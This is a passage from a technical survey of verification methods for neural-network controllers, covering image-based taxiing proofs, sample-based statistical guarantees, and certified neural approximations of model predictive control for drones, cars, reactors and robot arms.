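The guarantee is called semi-probabilistic because it covers all of these images but only a sample of starting states. The group uses the share of sampled starts that pass to compute a lower bound on the probability that a new start is safe. With 2,000 starts and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 3 percentage points below that share, so it cannot exceed 97 per cent. The group also uses the verifier's bounds during training to make the controller easier to verify.

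Ma's group tried this on taxiing in X-Plane, on lane following in the driving simulator CARLA, and on an F1Tenth, the same type of one-tenth-scale car as in the lidar experiments. Their controllers had higher safety bounds than those from three earlier methods and earned similar rewards. The F1Tenth used a camera in a miniature city, and the group adapted the CARLA generator to this setting with 400 hand-labelled photographs. They describe their performance tests as simulated trajectories, so it is unclear how much the physical car drove.

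Four hundred photographs are also too few to support an assumption about every possible image. Even if all 400 were within ε of a generated image, up to 1 in 130 images from the same surroundings could still be farther than ε from every generated image, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Tighter sets and more faithful images

Katz's method also produces a lot of excess because it combines the extreme states with the extreme steering angles as if they were unrelated, as the loose method did in the lane-keeping example, and then rounds the result up to whole cells at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduce both kinds of excess in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They analyse the generator, controller and equations of motion as one function (composition), which accounts for how the steering depends on the state, and follow the aircraft through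 two control steps before rounding to cells (unrolling).

On the taxiing problem, the final region around the centreline had 661 cells (4 per cent of the grid) with Katz's method, 383 with composition and 240 (1.5 per cent) with both improvements. The computation took 51 hours with composition alone and 3,955 hours with both.

Rounding causes even more trouble when the state barely changes between steps. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that uses a camera to brake for a stopped vehicle. The controller acts 20 times a second, and each cell covers 60 centimetres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. Suppose the car is 60 metres away and moving at up to 0.3 metres per second. It travels at most 1.5 centimetres in a step, but the computed set extends into the next cell, and the analysis then treats that whole cell as reachable. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the set reaches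 the stopped vehicle, although the car can have moved only 1.5 metres.

As a result, the one-step method could not prove any cell safe. Unrolling three steps proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463, which left 3,868 undecided.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled all of the undecided cells, finding one unsafe and the rest safe. Much of the improvement came from also working backwards from the collision states. The whole computation took 1,043 hours on graphics processors.

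They also proposed a better replacement for the camera, a stochastic world model whose extra inputs can be physical quantities. In the colour version of the braking-car example, the extra input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A reader can tell which lighting a proof over this range covers, whereas a range of −0.8 to 0.8 for z₁ does not correspond to any particular conditions.

The group compared the images with held-out simulator frames. In the table, pixel error is the root mean square error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a structural similarity of 1 means two images are identical.

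| Task | Image source | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxiing | GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

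The taxiing comparison is convincing because the world model did better even though the GAN's training data included the test frames. The colour comparison is less fair, since the world model received the sun's actual height for each frame while the GAN's extra inputs stayed at the middle of their range.

These scores also compare each real frame with a single generated one, so they don't test whether some setting of the extra inputs reproduces the real frame, as the proof requires. Katz's search for the closest generated image was a better test of this. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces, and all their images come from simulators.

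For taxiing, they measured only image quality and did not repeat the verification. For the braking car in colour, they used a simpler vision network than the original benchmark's. They proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe in 550 hours of computing, and they estimate that finishing the remaining 1,825 cells would bring the total to about 3,600 hours.

### Modelling the runway with geometry

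Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, use geometry instead of a trained generator. Their aircraft is landing, and they model the runway as two straight edge lines. In an ideal pinhole camera with focal length f, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance

fX/Z

from the middle of the image. A runway edge 20 metres to the side therefore appears twice as far from the middle at 500 metres as at 1,000. Each pixel is 1 if a runway edge passes through it and 0 if not.

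The verifier needs this camera as a ReLU network, which can't divide one input by another exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry move the division into the equations of motion by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. Deciding which pixels a line crosses takes only additions and sign comparisons, so they could choose the network's weights by hand. A 16 by 16 image needs 17,408 neurons for each runway edge. They connect this network to the controller, as Katz's group did with the generator.

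The advantage is that anyone can see what the model leaves out. It has no shadows, clouds, centreline dashes, crossing runways or camera noise, so it can't reproduce any of the failures found in X-Plane. Missing conditions are much harder to identify in a trained generator.

The only demonstration is a small numerical example. The aircraft flies at constant speed, always lined up with the runway, and must avoid one unsafe region for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the controller is safe, but they divided the states into 4,096 regions and report verification times for at most 600 of them, with an average of 76 seconds per region.

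### Perception as a table of error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, remove the images from the analysis altogether, as Watson and colleagues later did with the racing car's lidar scans. They ran a full-size TaxiNet, with 24 layers and colour input, on 11,108 labelled images from their industrial partner. They sorted positions into five classes and headings into three, then counted how often the network confused one class with another. These are the results for heading:

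| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The group put these probabilities into a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. A program then computes the probability that, within a chosen number of steps, the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The computation takes less than a tenth of a second.

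Two steps are enough to show how an error builds up. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight. The network correctly places it at the centre with probability 0.842, and places it to the left with probability 0.010. The controller wrongly turns right if the estimate is "centre, pointing left", "left, pointing straight" or "left, pointing left". The total probability is

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.304 = 0.266.

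The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right, and another right turn would take it past 35 degrees. With the error rates for this state, the probability of that turn is

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037.

Multiplying the two gives about a 1 per cent chance of failing in this way within two steps. The chance of failing by turning left twice is only about 5 in a million. The two chances differ mainly because the network recognises a left heading 96 per cent of the time and a right heading only 52 per cent. Păsăreanu's group suggests that the camera's position may be responsible. An engineer could use this result to decide which training images to collect next.

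The probabilities depend on a crude model. According to Watson and colleagues, who used the same classes, "centre" includes everything up to 1.6 metres from the line, so the model can't represent Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement. The zero in the table is also doubtful. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.14 per cent. At that rate, a second wrong left turn would be about 20 times as likely. The group's confidence intervals also leave out errors that never occurred in the data.

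A more serious problem is that the model treats the errors at each step as independent. An error with probability 0.304 then happens five times in a row only 0.3 per cent of the time. But a shadow that causes an error will probably still be there in the next image and cause it again. The generator-based proofs don't have this weakness, because they allow any sequence of generated images, including the same bad one at every step.

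Păsăreanu's group also added a check that runs while the aircraft is moving and uses the activity of the network's neurons to reject images likely to produce an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and on these the network classified heading correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent on all images. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it stops after a set number of rejections in a row. The model gives three rejections in a row a probability of about 0.6 per cent, but a lasting shadow would make them much more likely. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) also uses checks during operation, on the grounds that current methods cannot verify or certify aircraft systems with learned components.

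### Tests on a real aircraft

None of these analyses included a test on a real aircraft. Boeing (2025) tested automatic taxiing at a NASA site in California on a Cessna Caravan, the type of aircraft that Katz's group modelled. Engineers in a trailer sent taxi instructions to the aircraft, and the pilots on board largely kept their hands off the controls. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that the system uses machine learning. The tests were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency to work out what regulators should require of safety-related AI.

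Boeing mentions neither TaxiNet nor a formal proof in its account of the tests, so they are not evidence for any of the guarantees above. They show that engineers can collect camera images from a real taxiing aircraft. If such images were labelled, researchers could use them to measure how much real runway views differ from the closest images their generators can produce.

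## Guarantees estimated from samples

Engineers run a controller many times from random starts to obtain a statistical guarantee instead of a proof over every state. For example, they might say with 99 per cent confidence that a drone crashes in at most 1 per cent of runs when its starts and disturbances come from a given distribution. The method works with any network and any simulator, however complicated. Papers often call the result a formal guarantee because the mathematics is rigorous.

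A guarantee estimated from samples allows some failures and doesn't show where they are. Suppose a drone crashes from every state in one corner of its starting region and from nowhere else, and the corner holds half a per cent of the region's volume. The claim that the drone has at most a 1 per cent chance of crashing is true if its starting state is chosen uniformly at random, but a drone that always takes off from that corner will always crash.

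### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above some limit ε, this chance is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − β that p is at most ε, an engineer therefore needs n runs without a failure, where

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β, or n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, this gives 459 runs. The 99 per cent confidence means that a controller that fails more than 1 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing the test. Raising the confidence to 99.99 per cent only doubles the number of runs, but lowering the failure limit to 0.1 per cent multiplies it by ten.

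Small tests support surprisingly little. Ten safe runs out of ten show only that a controller is safe at least 74 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. With k failures in n runs, the condition becomes

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k.

Nine safe runs out of ten, the score of each TD3 network in the uncovered hallway, support only about 61 per cent.

Hoeffding's bound is simpler to use when there are many failures. Let X be 1 if a run fails and 0 if not, and let p̂ be the share of n runs that fail. Markov's inequality says that a positive quantity exceeds a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applied to an exponential of the total error, it gives, for any s > 0,

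P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−snt) (E e^(s(p − X)))ⁿ.

Hoeffding showed that the mean in brackets is at most e^(s²/8), because X varies over a range of width 1. The right side is then smallest at s = 4t, which leaves

P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

For a margin t of 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence, n is about 23,000, or about 26,500 if the estimate must be accurate in both directions. The smaller figure is about 50 times the 459 runs above because the bound must hold for every failure rate, including rates near one half, where samples vary most. Engineers have also used the bound to validate a network that replaces model predictive control.

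### Shrinking a learned safe set

Researchers often train a network V to estimate how far a robot can stay from danger if it steers as well as possible from state x. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the learned safe set, which usually includes some unsafe states. Engineers can remove them by raising the threshold from 0 to δ.

Scenario optimisation is one way to choose δ. It finds the best design that works in every sampled scenario, then bounds the chance that the design fails in a new one. Suppose an engineer simulates 459 random starts and three runs fail, starting from states where V is −0.30, 0.02 and 0.11. A threshold just above 0.11 excludes all three. With 99 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of all starts lie above the threshold and still fail, since otherwise the 459 samples would probably have included a failure there.

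If only a quarter of all starts lie above the threshold, that 1 per cent could be 4 per cent of the safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that avoids this by drawing its samples from the reduced set and applying the binomial condition above.

Conformal prediction bounds the size of a new error using a calibration sample of n errors from runs held out of training. An engineer sorts these errors from smallest to largest. A new error from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the order, so with probability at least 1 − α it is no larger than the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 errors and α = 0.1, the bound is the 90th smallest error. For a safe set, the error is how much V overestimates safety, and δ is the allowance for it. The probability 1 − α is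 an average over possible calibration samples, and the binomial condition again gives a separate confidence for the sample actually collected.

If runs fail even from the states with the highest V, no threshold helps and the verified set is empty.

### Comparisons on the F1Tenth car

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) reports several empty sets. One of the simulated systems was an F1Tenth car with seven state variables, including tyre slip, and speeds up to 8 metres per second. The researchers wanted to find the states from which the car can stay on the track for the next second. They allowed a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the samples were misleading. Meeting both limits takes about 36,800 runs without a failure.

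They compared three ways of training V. DeepReach trains V to satisfy the differential equation that the true value obeys. Distillation trains V to copy approximate values from an MPC program that tries many random command sequences. Their own method trains V to do both.

| Simulated system | DeepReach | Distillation | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone moving vertically | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
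| Quadrotor avoiding a pillar | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| F1Tenth car | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |

The figures are the sizes of the verified safe sets. For the vertical drone, a grid computation put the true size at 26.2 per cent, so the combined method recovered nearly all of the safe set. The scale for the car is less clear because the same column lists an unverified set from another method at 167 per cent. The combined method also needed enough data. For the car, it kept nothing with 150,000 sampled starts and 76 per cent with 300,000.

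In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested three families of learned methods on a similar F1Tenth model, and all of them kept verified sets, which covered between 21 and 51 per cent of the drivable states. The test, which used a million simulated starts, was easier because it allowed 1 per cent of starts to fail, but harder because it required two seconds of safety. Feng and colleagues' combined method produced the largest sets, so better training explains at least part of the improvement.

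A verified set of this kind can still perform badly in use. Wang and colleagues trained the combined method five times with the full state as input. When they used V to correct a racing controller in simulated races, one of the five networks had collisions in 6 of 100 trials. This is consistent with the 1 per cent bound, which covers two seconds of driving from uniformly random starts. A race lasts longer, and a fast driver spends much of it near the edge of the safe set, where an error in V matters most.

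### Testing a network before it flies

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) make the statistical test part of training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They start with a small ellipsoid of states in which a linear controller is provably stable on a linear model. They train a network on scenarios from the ellipsoid, then test it in simulation on new random ones. They add any failures to the training set and resume training. A network passes when the test shows, with 99 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is at most 1 per cent. Once it passes, they stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat.

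The quadrotor network receives all twelve state variables and sets the four rotor thrusts 50 times a second. Its final ellipsoid had 224 times the volume of the first, compared with 6 times for a cart balancing a pole. The difference comes almost entirely from the number of dimensions, because both increases amount to widening the ellipsoid by about 57 per cent in every direction. Four other reinforcement learning methods failed the test on the quadrotor, with violations in 5 to 48 per cent of runs even in the small ellipsoid.

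Repeating the test lowers the confidence it provides. If a training loop tests 20 networks that each fail slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 18 per cent, even with fresh samples for each test. Dividing the 1 per cent risk among 20 planned tests keeps the overall chance at or below 1 per cent, but each test then needs 757 safe runs instead of 459.

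Curcio and colleagues flew two of their networks through waypoints in an indoor cage with motion-capture cameras and a powerful fan. Both networks completed the course, but the linear controller failed when the fan was on. The sampled disturbances did not include the fan, so these flights are evidence of robustness beyond the guarantee, though they do not measure a failure rate.

Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, used the same procedure to find networks small enough for a microcontroller. The networks have two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. The group trained them at this size because compressing a larger network after the test would change its commands and invalidate the result. For the quadrotor, they tried five sizes at two command rates:

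| Training method | Passed at 50 commands per second | Passed at 100 commands per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their method, network alone | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Their method, network correcting a linear controller | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, either design | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In bench tests on a 128-megahertz microcontroller, the quadrotor and cart-pole networks needed 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory and took 10 to 259 microseconds to compute each command, at most 2.6 per cent of the time available.

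### When the simulator is wrong

Cao and colleagues then flew the best passing network of each design on a real quadrotor. The network that worked alone completed the course, but the one that corrected a linear controller crashed at both command rates. Its design had passed the simulated test at every size, and the network itself had flown better than the other one in the manufacturer's more detailed simulator. The group blames the linear controller, which they had designed from an inaccurate model of the drone.

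The main objection to guarantees based on simulated runs is that adding more runs does not measure the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers can require a safety margin large enough to cover the gap, or use data from the real machine.

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* estimates both value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk for the lidar car. It scores each run by how far the car fell short of its required clearance from the walls. The shortfall is negative if the car had clearance to spare, so a near miss scores worse than a comfortable pass. The value-at-risk at 90 per cent is a shortfall that at least 90 per cent of runs do not exceed. The conditional value-at-risk is the average shortfall in the worst 10 per cent of runs.

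The group trained six new networks and simulated 50,000 runs of each with three lidar models. The first is the ideal equation with a little noise. The second loses five random rays for the whole run. The third is a generative network trained on real scans from the 2019 hallway. With this many runs, the group can bound the value-at-risk at 95 per cent confidence by reading off the 91.6th percentile instead of the 90th. These are the bounds in centimetres:

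| Network | Ideal lidar | Five rays lost | Trained on real scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (DDPG) | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 2 (TD3) | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 3 (DDPG) | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| 4 (DDPG) | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 (TD3) | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 (TD3) | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

All six networks look safe with the ideal lidar model and unsafe with the other two. Network 1 has the most clearance in the ideal model and the worst result in the model trained on real scans. In the model trained on real scans, every TD3 network does better than every DDPG network, as in the real hallway. The ideal model does not show this difference, so the real scans added useful information.

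The group also worked out how much margin would be enough. If the real car never strays more than Δ from its simulated path, its clearance shrinks by at most Δ, so a network with 9 centimetres to spare can tolerate a Δ of 9 centimetres. Between the second and third lidar models, the largest Δ the group measured was 2.6 to 2.9 metres, depending on the network. A car that turns too late soon ends up far from its planned path, even if its clearance falls short by only a few centimetres. A less strict version of the rule, which averages over the worst runs, gave upper limits of 1.6 to 2.5 metres on the shortfall, while the actual shortfalls were 10 to 18 centimetres. These limits are correct but far too loose to show that the car is safe.

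For all six networks, the model trained on real scans produced steering commands closer to those from real scans than the other two models did, but for one network the commands still looked quite different. The comparison covered only the first three seconds of each drive, before the difficult part of the turn.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use recorded runs more directly. They train a network to predict the robot's motion and use conformal prediction to find how far real runs stray from the predictions. A verifier then checks whether every state within those error limits is safe. The limits have to hold at every step of a run, so one approach divides the total error probability equally among the steps. For a run of 50 steps with a total of 10 per cent, each step is allowed 0.2 per cent. With 1,000 calibration runs,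 the limit at each step is the second-largest prediction error recorded at that step.

The final bound takes the share of sampled starts that pass, subtracts a Hoeffding margin, and multiplies the result by 0.9 to account for prediction errors and by 0.95 for the confidence level. Even if all 2,000 test starts pass, the bound is only 83 per cent. The theorem also assumes that the error limits hold with 90 per cent probability from each start, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starts. Subtracting 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9 would remove the need for this assumption and barely lower the bound.

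The method could use runs of a real robot for calibration, but Ma and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Two competing methods also had high safety bounds over long periods on the simulated quadrotors, because their drones had learned to stay almost still.

Engineers can also skip the simulator and count failures on the machine itself. For the small racing car, 459 runs of seven seconds would take less than an hour of driving, plus the time to reset the car. Showing that it crashes less than once in a million runs would take 4.6 million runs, or just over a year of non-stop driving.

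## Neural networks that replace model predictive control

Engineers can train a network to copy a controller that already has a guarantee, then prove that the copy is close enough for the guarantee to still hold. They usually copy model predictive control (MPC). Tagliabue and How did this for a quadrotor, but did not bound the difference between the network and the MPC. Other researchers have tried to bound this difference, or to build a controller that stays safe however large the difference is.

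### What MPC guarantees

At each step, an MPC program starts from the measured state x₀ and looks for the N commands that minimise

J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + V(x_N).

Here ℓ is the cost of one step, which is zero at the target, and V stands for the cost after the plan ends. Every planned state and command must stay within the limits, such as a maximum joint speed or the position of a wall. The plan must also end in the terminal set, a small region around the target where a simple feedback rule keeps the system inside the region and within all the limits.

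Suppose the program finds a safe ten-step plan. After the robot carries out the first command, nine are left, and the feedback rule supplies a tenth. This shifted plan is also safe, so a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next, a property called recursive feasibility. By induction, the robot respects the limits forever. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) points out that losing feasibility at any step can lead to a violation, because the robot then has no safe plan to follow.

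The robot also converges to its target. Engineers choose V so that each step of the feedback rule inside the terminal set lowers V by at least the cost of that step. The shifted plan then has a J at least ℓ(x₀, u₀) lower than the old plan's, and the new optimal plan's J is no higher than the shifted plan's. J can't fall below zero, so the step costs must shrink to zero. The lowest achievable J therefore works as a Lyapunov function.

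All of this assumes that the solver finishes in time. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) reports an average solving time of 1.6 seconds and a maximum of 9.6 seconds for a simulated quadcopter that needs a command every 0.1 seconds. A better starting guess would have reduced these times. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* presents a solver fast enough to plan in real time for several systems, including a quadcopter and a landing rocket.

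Some small onboard processors cannot solve an MPC problem in real time. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses networks for this reason on a cart-pole and a small balancing unicycle robot. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) reports that the unicycle robot's network runs on board in under 0.3 milliseconds, while the solver takes several hundred milliseconds on a desktop computer.

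### How the guarantee carries over

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, give an argument with two premises:

1. The MPC keeps its guarantees even if every command is wrong by up to η.
2. The network's command is within η of the MPC's command in every state that the loop visits.

The network's command is then the MPC's command plus an error that the MPC can tolerate, so the MPC's guarantees hold for the network too. The network can have any size or structure, because only its outputs matter. Choosing η is difficult because a larger η makes the second premise easier to satisfy and the first one harder.

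To satisfy the first premise, engineers give the MPC stricter limits than the real ones, called tightened constraints. In the lane-keeping example with a kerb, let η be 0.05, so that each wrong command can move the car half a centimetre away from its plan. If nothing corrects this, the car can be 5 centimetres off after ten steps and 10 after twenty. The feedback rule in tube MPC limits this build-up. If it corrects the sideways speed by 1 metre per second for each metre of deviation, it removes a tenth of the deviation at every step. After k steps, the deviation is at most 0.05(1 − 0.9ᵏ) metres, which is 3.3 centimetres after ten steps and never reaches 5. The MPC keeps the whole tube of possible deviations around the plan clear of the kerb and reserves part of the command range for the feedback and the error.

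In general, if one step can add a deviation of at most w and the feedback multiplies the existing deviation by ρ, the tube's size after k steps is

w(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

This stays bounded only if ρ is less than 1. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) gives an example without such feedback, a 1-kilogram drone that moves only vertically. Its thrust may be wrong by up to 3 newtons, and the paper's bound lets deviations grow by 5 per cent at each of the plan's 30 steps. By the end of the 1.5-second plan, the MPC has to allow for a deviation of 9.4 metres. The tightening removes 31 per cent of the drone's altitude range and 37 per cent of its speed range. A constant error of 3 newtons would move the drone only about 3 metres in that time, so most of the altitude range is lost because the bound is loose.

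Loose bounds can make the method useless. For a simulated chemical reactor, Hertneck and colleagues designed an MPC that tolerates an error of 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2. For the same reactor and 180-step plans, an older way of tightening the constraints would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, and no network could be trained to that accuracy.

### Showing that the network is close enough everywhere

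Hertneck and colleagues tested the second premise statistically. They trained a network on 1.6 million MPC solutions for the reactor, then compared its commands with the MPC's at every step of 34,980 simulated runs. In 99.87 per cent of the runs, the difference never exceeded η. Hoeffding's bound then gives 99 per cent confidence that a new run from the same distribution of starting states has at least a 99 per cent chance of being stable and staying within the limits. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The network computed each command in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC.

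A deterministic proof has to cover the states between the samples. Suppose the network's error is at most e at a sample, and consider a state at distance δ from it. Between the two, the MPC's command changes by at most L₁δ and the network's by at most L₂δ, where L₁ and L₂ are their Lipschitz constants. The error at the new state is therefore at most

e + (L₁ + L₂)δ.

To keep this within η, every state needs a sample within

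δ = (η − e)/(L₁ + L₂).

With a combined Lipschitz constant of 10, η = 0.1 and e = 0.05, δ is 0.005. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, neighbouring samples can be 0.01 apart along each axis, so a range of length 1 needs 100 samples per axis. Two state variables then need 10,000 samples, and four need 100 million. An arm with seven joints has fourteen state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and needs 10²⁸ samples. A computer that solved a billion MPC problems a second would take about 300 billion years to produce them. Training the network more accurately would not help enough, because even with no error at the samples, the arm would need 6 × 10²³ of them.

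Before training the network, Alsmeier and colleagues use this formula to decide how much data they need. They set limits on the error at the samples and on the network's Lipschitz constant, choose η, and calculate the sample spacing δ from these values. They then fill the state space with samples at that spacing. After training, they check that the network meets both limits. A simulated reactor with four state variables needed 6.4 million samples.

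In 100 new runs, the reactor network's largest error was 0.00086. The MPC had been designed to tolerate an error of 0.05, a far larger margin than these runs used, because the proof required it. The network was about 35 times faster than the MPC.

This proof depends on valid Lipschitz constants for both the network and the MPC. Alsmeier and colleagues can calculate a bound on the network's constant from its weights, but they estimated the MPC's constant from the slope of its control law at 10,000 points. If the control law is steeper somewhere between those points, the samples may be too far apart for the proof to hold. The proof also requires the nearest sample to any state to lie in the same smooth region of the control law, which close spacing alone does not ensure.

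Some MPC control laws are discontinuous. For example, a robot arm can often pass an obstacle on either side, and its MPC may switch sides between two neighbouring states. If the command jumps from −1 to 1, a continuous network must be wrong by at least 1 somewhere near the jump, so extra training data cannot help it meet an error bound η below 1.

Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* that when there are several alternative plans, ordinary regression learns their average, which may be unsafe. They instead trained a diffusion model, which turns random numbers into a plan by gradually removing noise. The model can represent all the alternatives, and they guide it to stay with the previously selected one. It controlled a real seven-joint KUKA arm 250 times a second and was more than 70 times faster than the solver. They aimed for fast, consistent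 motion rather than a proof.

### A robot arm that follows a moving target

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) applies the two-premise argument to the same type of arm. The position of the arm's tip depends on only four of the joints, so the model has eight state variables. The MPC chooses joint accelerations, and the arm's low-level controllers turn these into torques.

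The low-level controllers do not follow the commands exactly, so the MPC must also tolerate this error. The group compared recorded motions with the model's predictions, found discrepancies of up to 0.06, and designed for 0.1. The margin is sensible, but 0.1 is not a proven bound, and the discrepancies were larger at high accelerations.

They first ran the MPC itself, which computed a new plan every 0.4 seconds while a simple feedback rule corrected the motion 1,000 times a second. The arm's tip avoided obstacles while following a target that the user moved. When the target was out of reach, the MPC chose a safe position near it. In thousands of runs, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle. These runs are good evidence for the robust MPC but do not test the network. To make learning easier, the group trained the network on a version of the MPC that prevents only collisions between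 parts of the arm.

The network has 20 hidden layers and about 5 million parameters, and it learned from about 50 million examples. Its inputs are the eight state variables and the three coordinates of the target. It computes a command in about 1 millisecond, some 200 times faster than the MPC. With the network, the arm began to respond to a new target within 40 milliseconds, compared with 400 to 800 milliseconds with the MPC. The MPC fell behind when the target kept moving.

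The group could not establish the second premise. They split the total allowed error between the model and the network. To measure the network's error, they compared the states the arm would reach after one step under the network's command and under the predictive controller's, which is less strict than comparing the commands. The network stayed within its share of the allowed error at about 90 per cent of the sampled points.

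That is much weaker than it sounds, because a run passes through many states. If the errors were independent, only about 0.5 per cent of two-second runs (50 commands each) would stay within the allowance throughout. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher. Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not support a high-probability guarantee for whole runs.

They saw no failures when testing the network on the real arm, but it sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, which the guarantee would have ruled out. They attribute this mainly to measurement noise, which the design had not allowed for and which the strong feedback rule amplified.

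### Checking each plan before using it

Hose and colleagues avoid the second premise. Their network proposes a complete plan, and a program simulates it on the model before the robot moves. The program accepts the plan if it respects the limits, ends in the terminal set and has a cost-function value no higher than that of a fallback plan. The fallback is the unused part of the last accepted plan, followed by one command from the terminal feedback rule.

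The fallback is always safe, for the same reason that MPC is recursively feasible. Therefore, if the robot starts with a safe plan and the model is exact, it respects its limits and converges to the target with any network, even an untrained one. The proof is about the safety filter, and the network's accuracy only affects how often the filter uses the fallback.

Hose and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, a version of Hertneck's reactor and a quadcopter flying near a wall:

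| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| How often the fallback was applied | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Time for network and check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Average time for the MPC solver | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

The reactor's controller used its fallback almost half the time, although its network was nearly always safe. In 99.9 per cent of these cases, the network's plan scored worse than the fallback on the control objective, and it broke a limit in only 0.2 per cent. When the quadcopter's controller used its fallback, the network's plan broke a limit in 72.5 per cent of cases. In one simulated flight, the quadcopter crashed into a wall under the network alone, but avoided it when the fallback took over for three steps.

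*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation for the reactor's result. Near the target, both plans have almost zero cost, so a tiny difference is enough to reject the network's plan. The paper's filter also accepts a plan with a slightly higher cost than the fallback, as long as the excess is at most a fixed fraction of the previous step's cost. The total cost still falls at every step, so the system converges.

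Clement and colleagues also trained the network without giving it MPC solutions to copy. Training simulated the network's own plans and penalised broken limits, high cost and any failure to improve on the previous plan. Each network took at most 1.7 hours to train on a graphics processor. Hose and colleagues' quadcopter network took 37 hours, after 4,100 core-hours of computing MPC solutions. Clement and colleagues still used an MPC solver to select starting states from which a safe plan exists.

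In simulations of a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a robot arm, Clement and colleagues' filter applied between 97.2 and 99.1 per cent of the network's plans. Their proof depends on the terminal set having certain properties, which they established for the vehicle and the arm. For the quadcopter and the chain, they only checked a dense sample of states.

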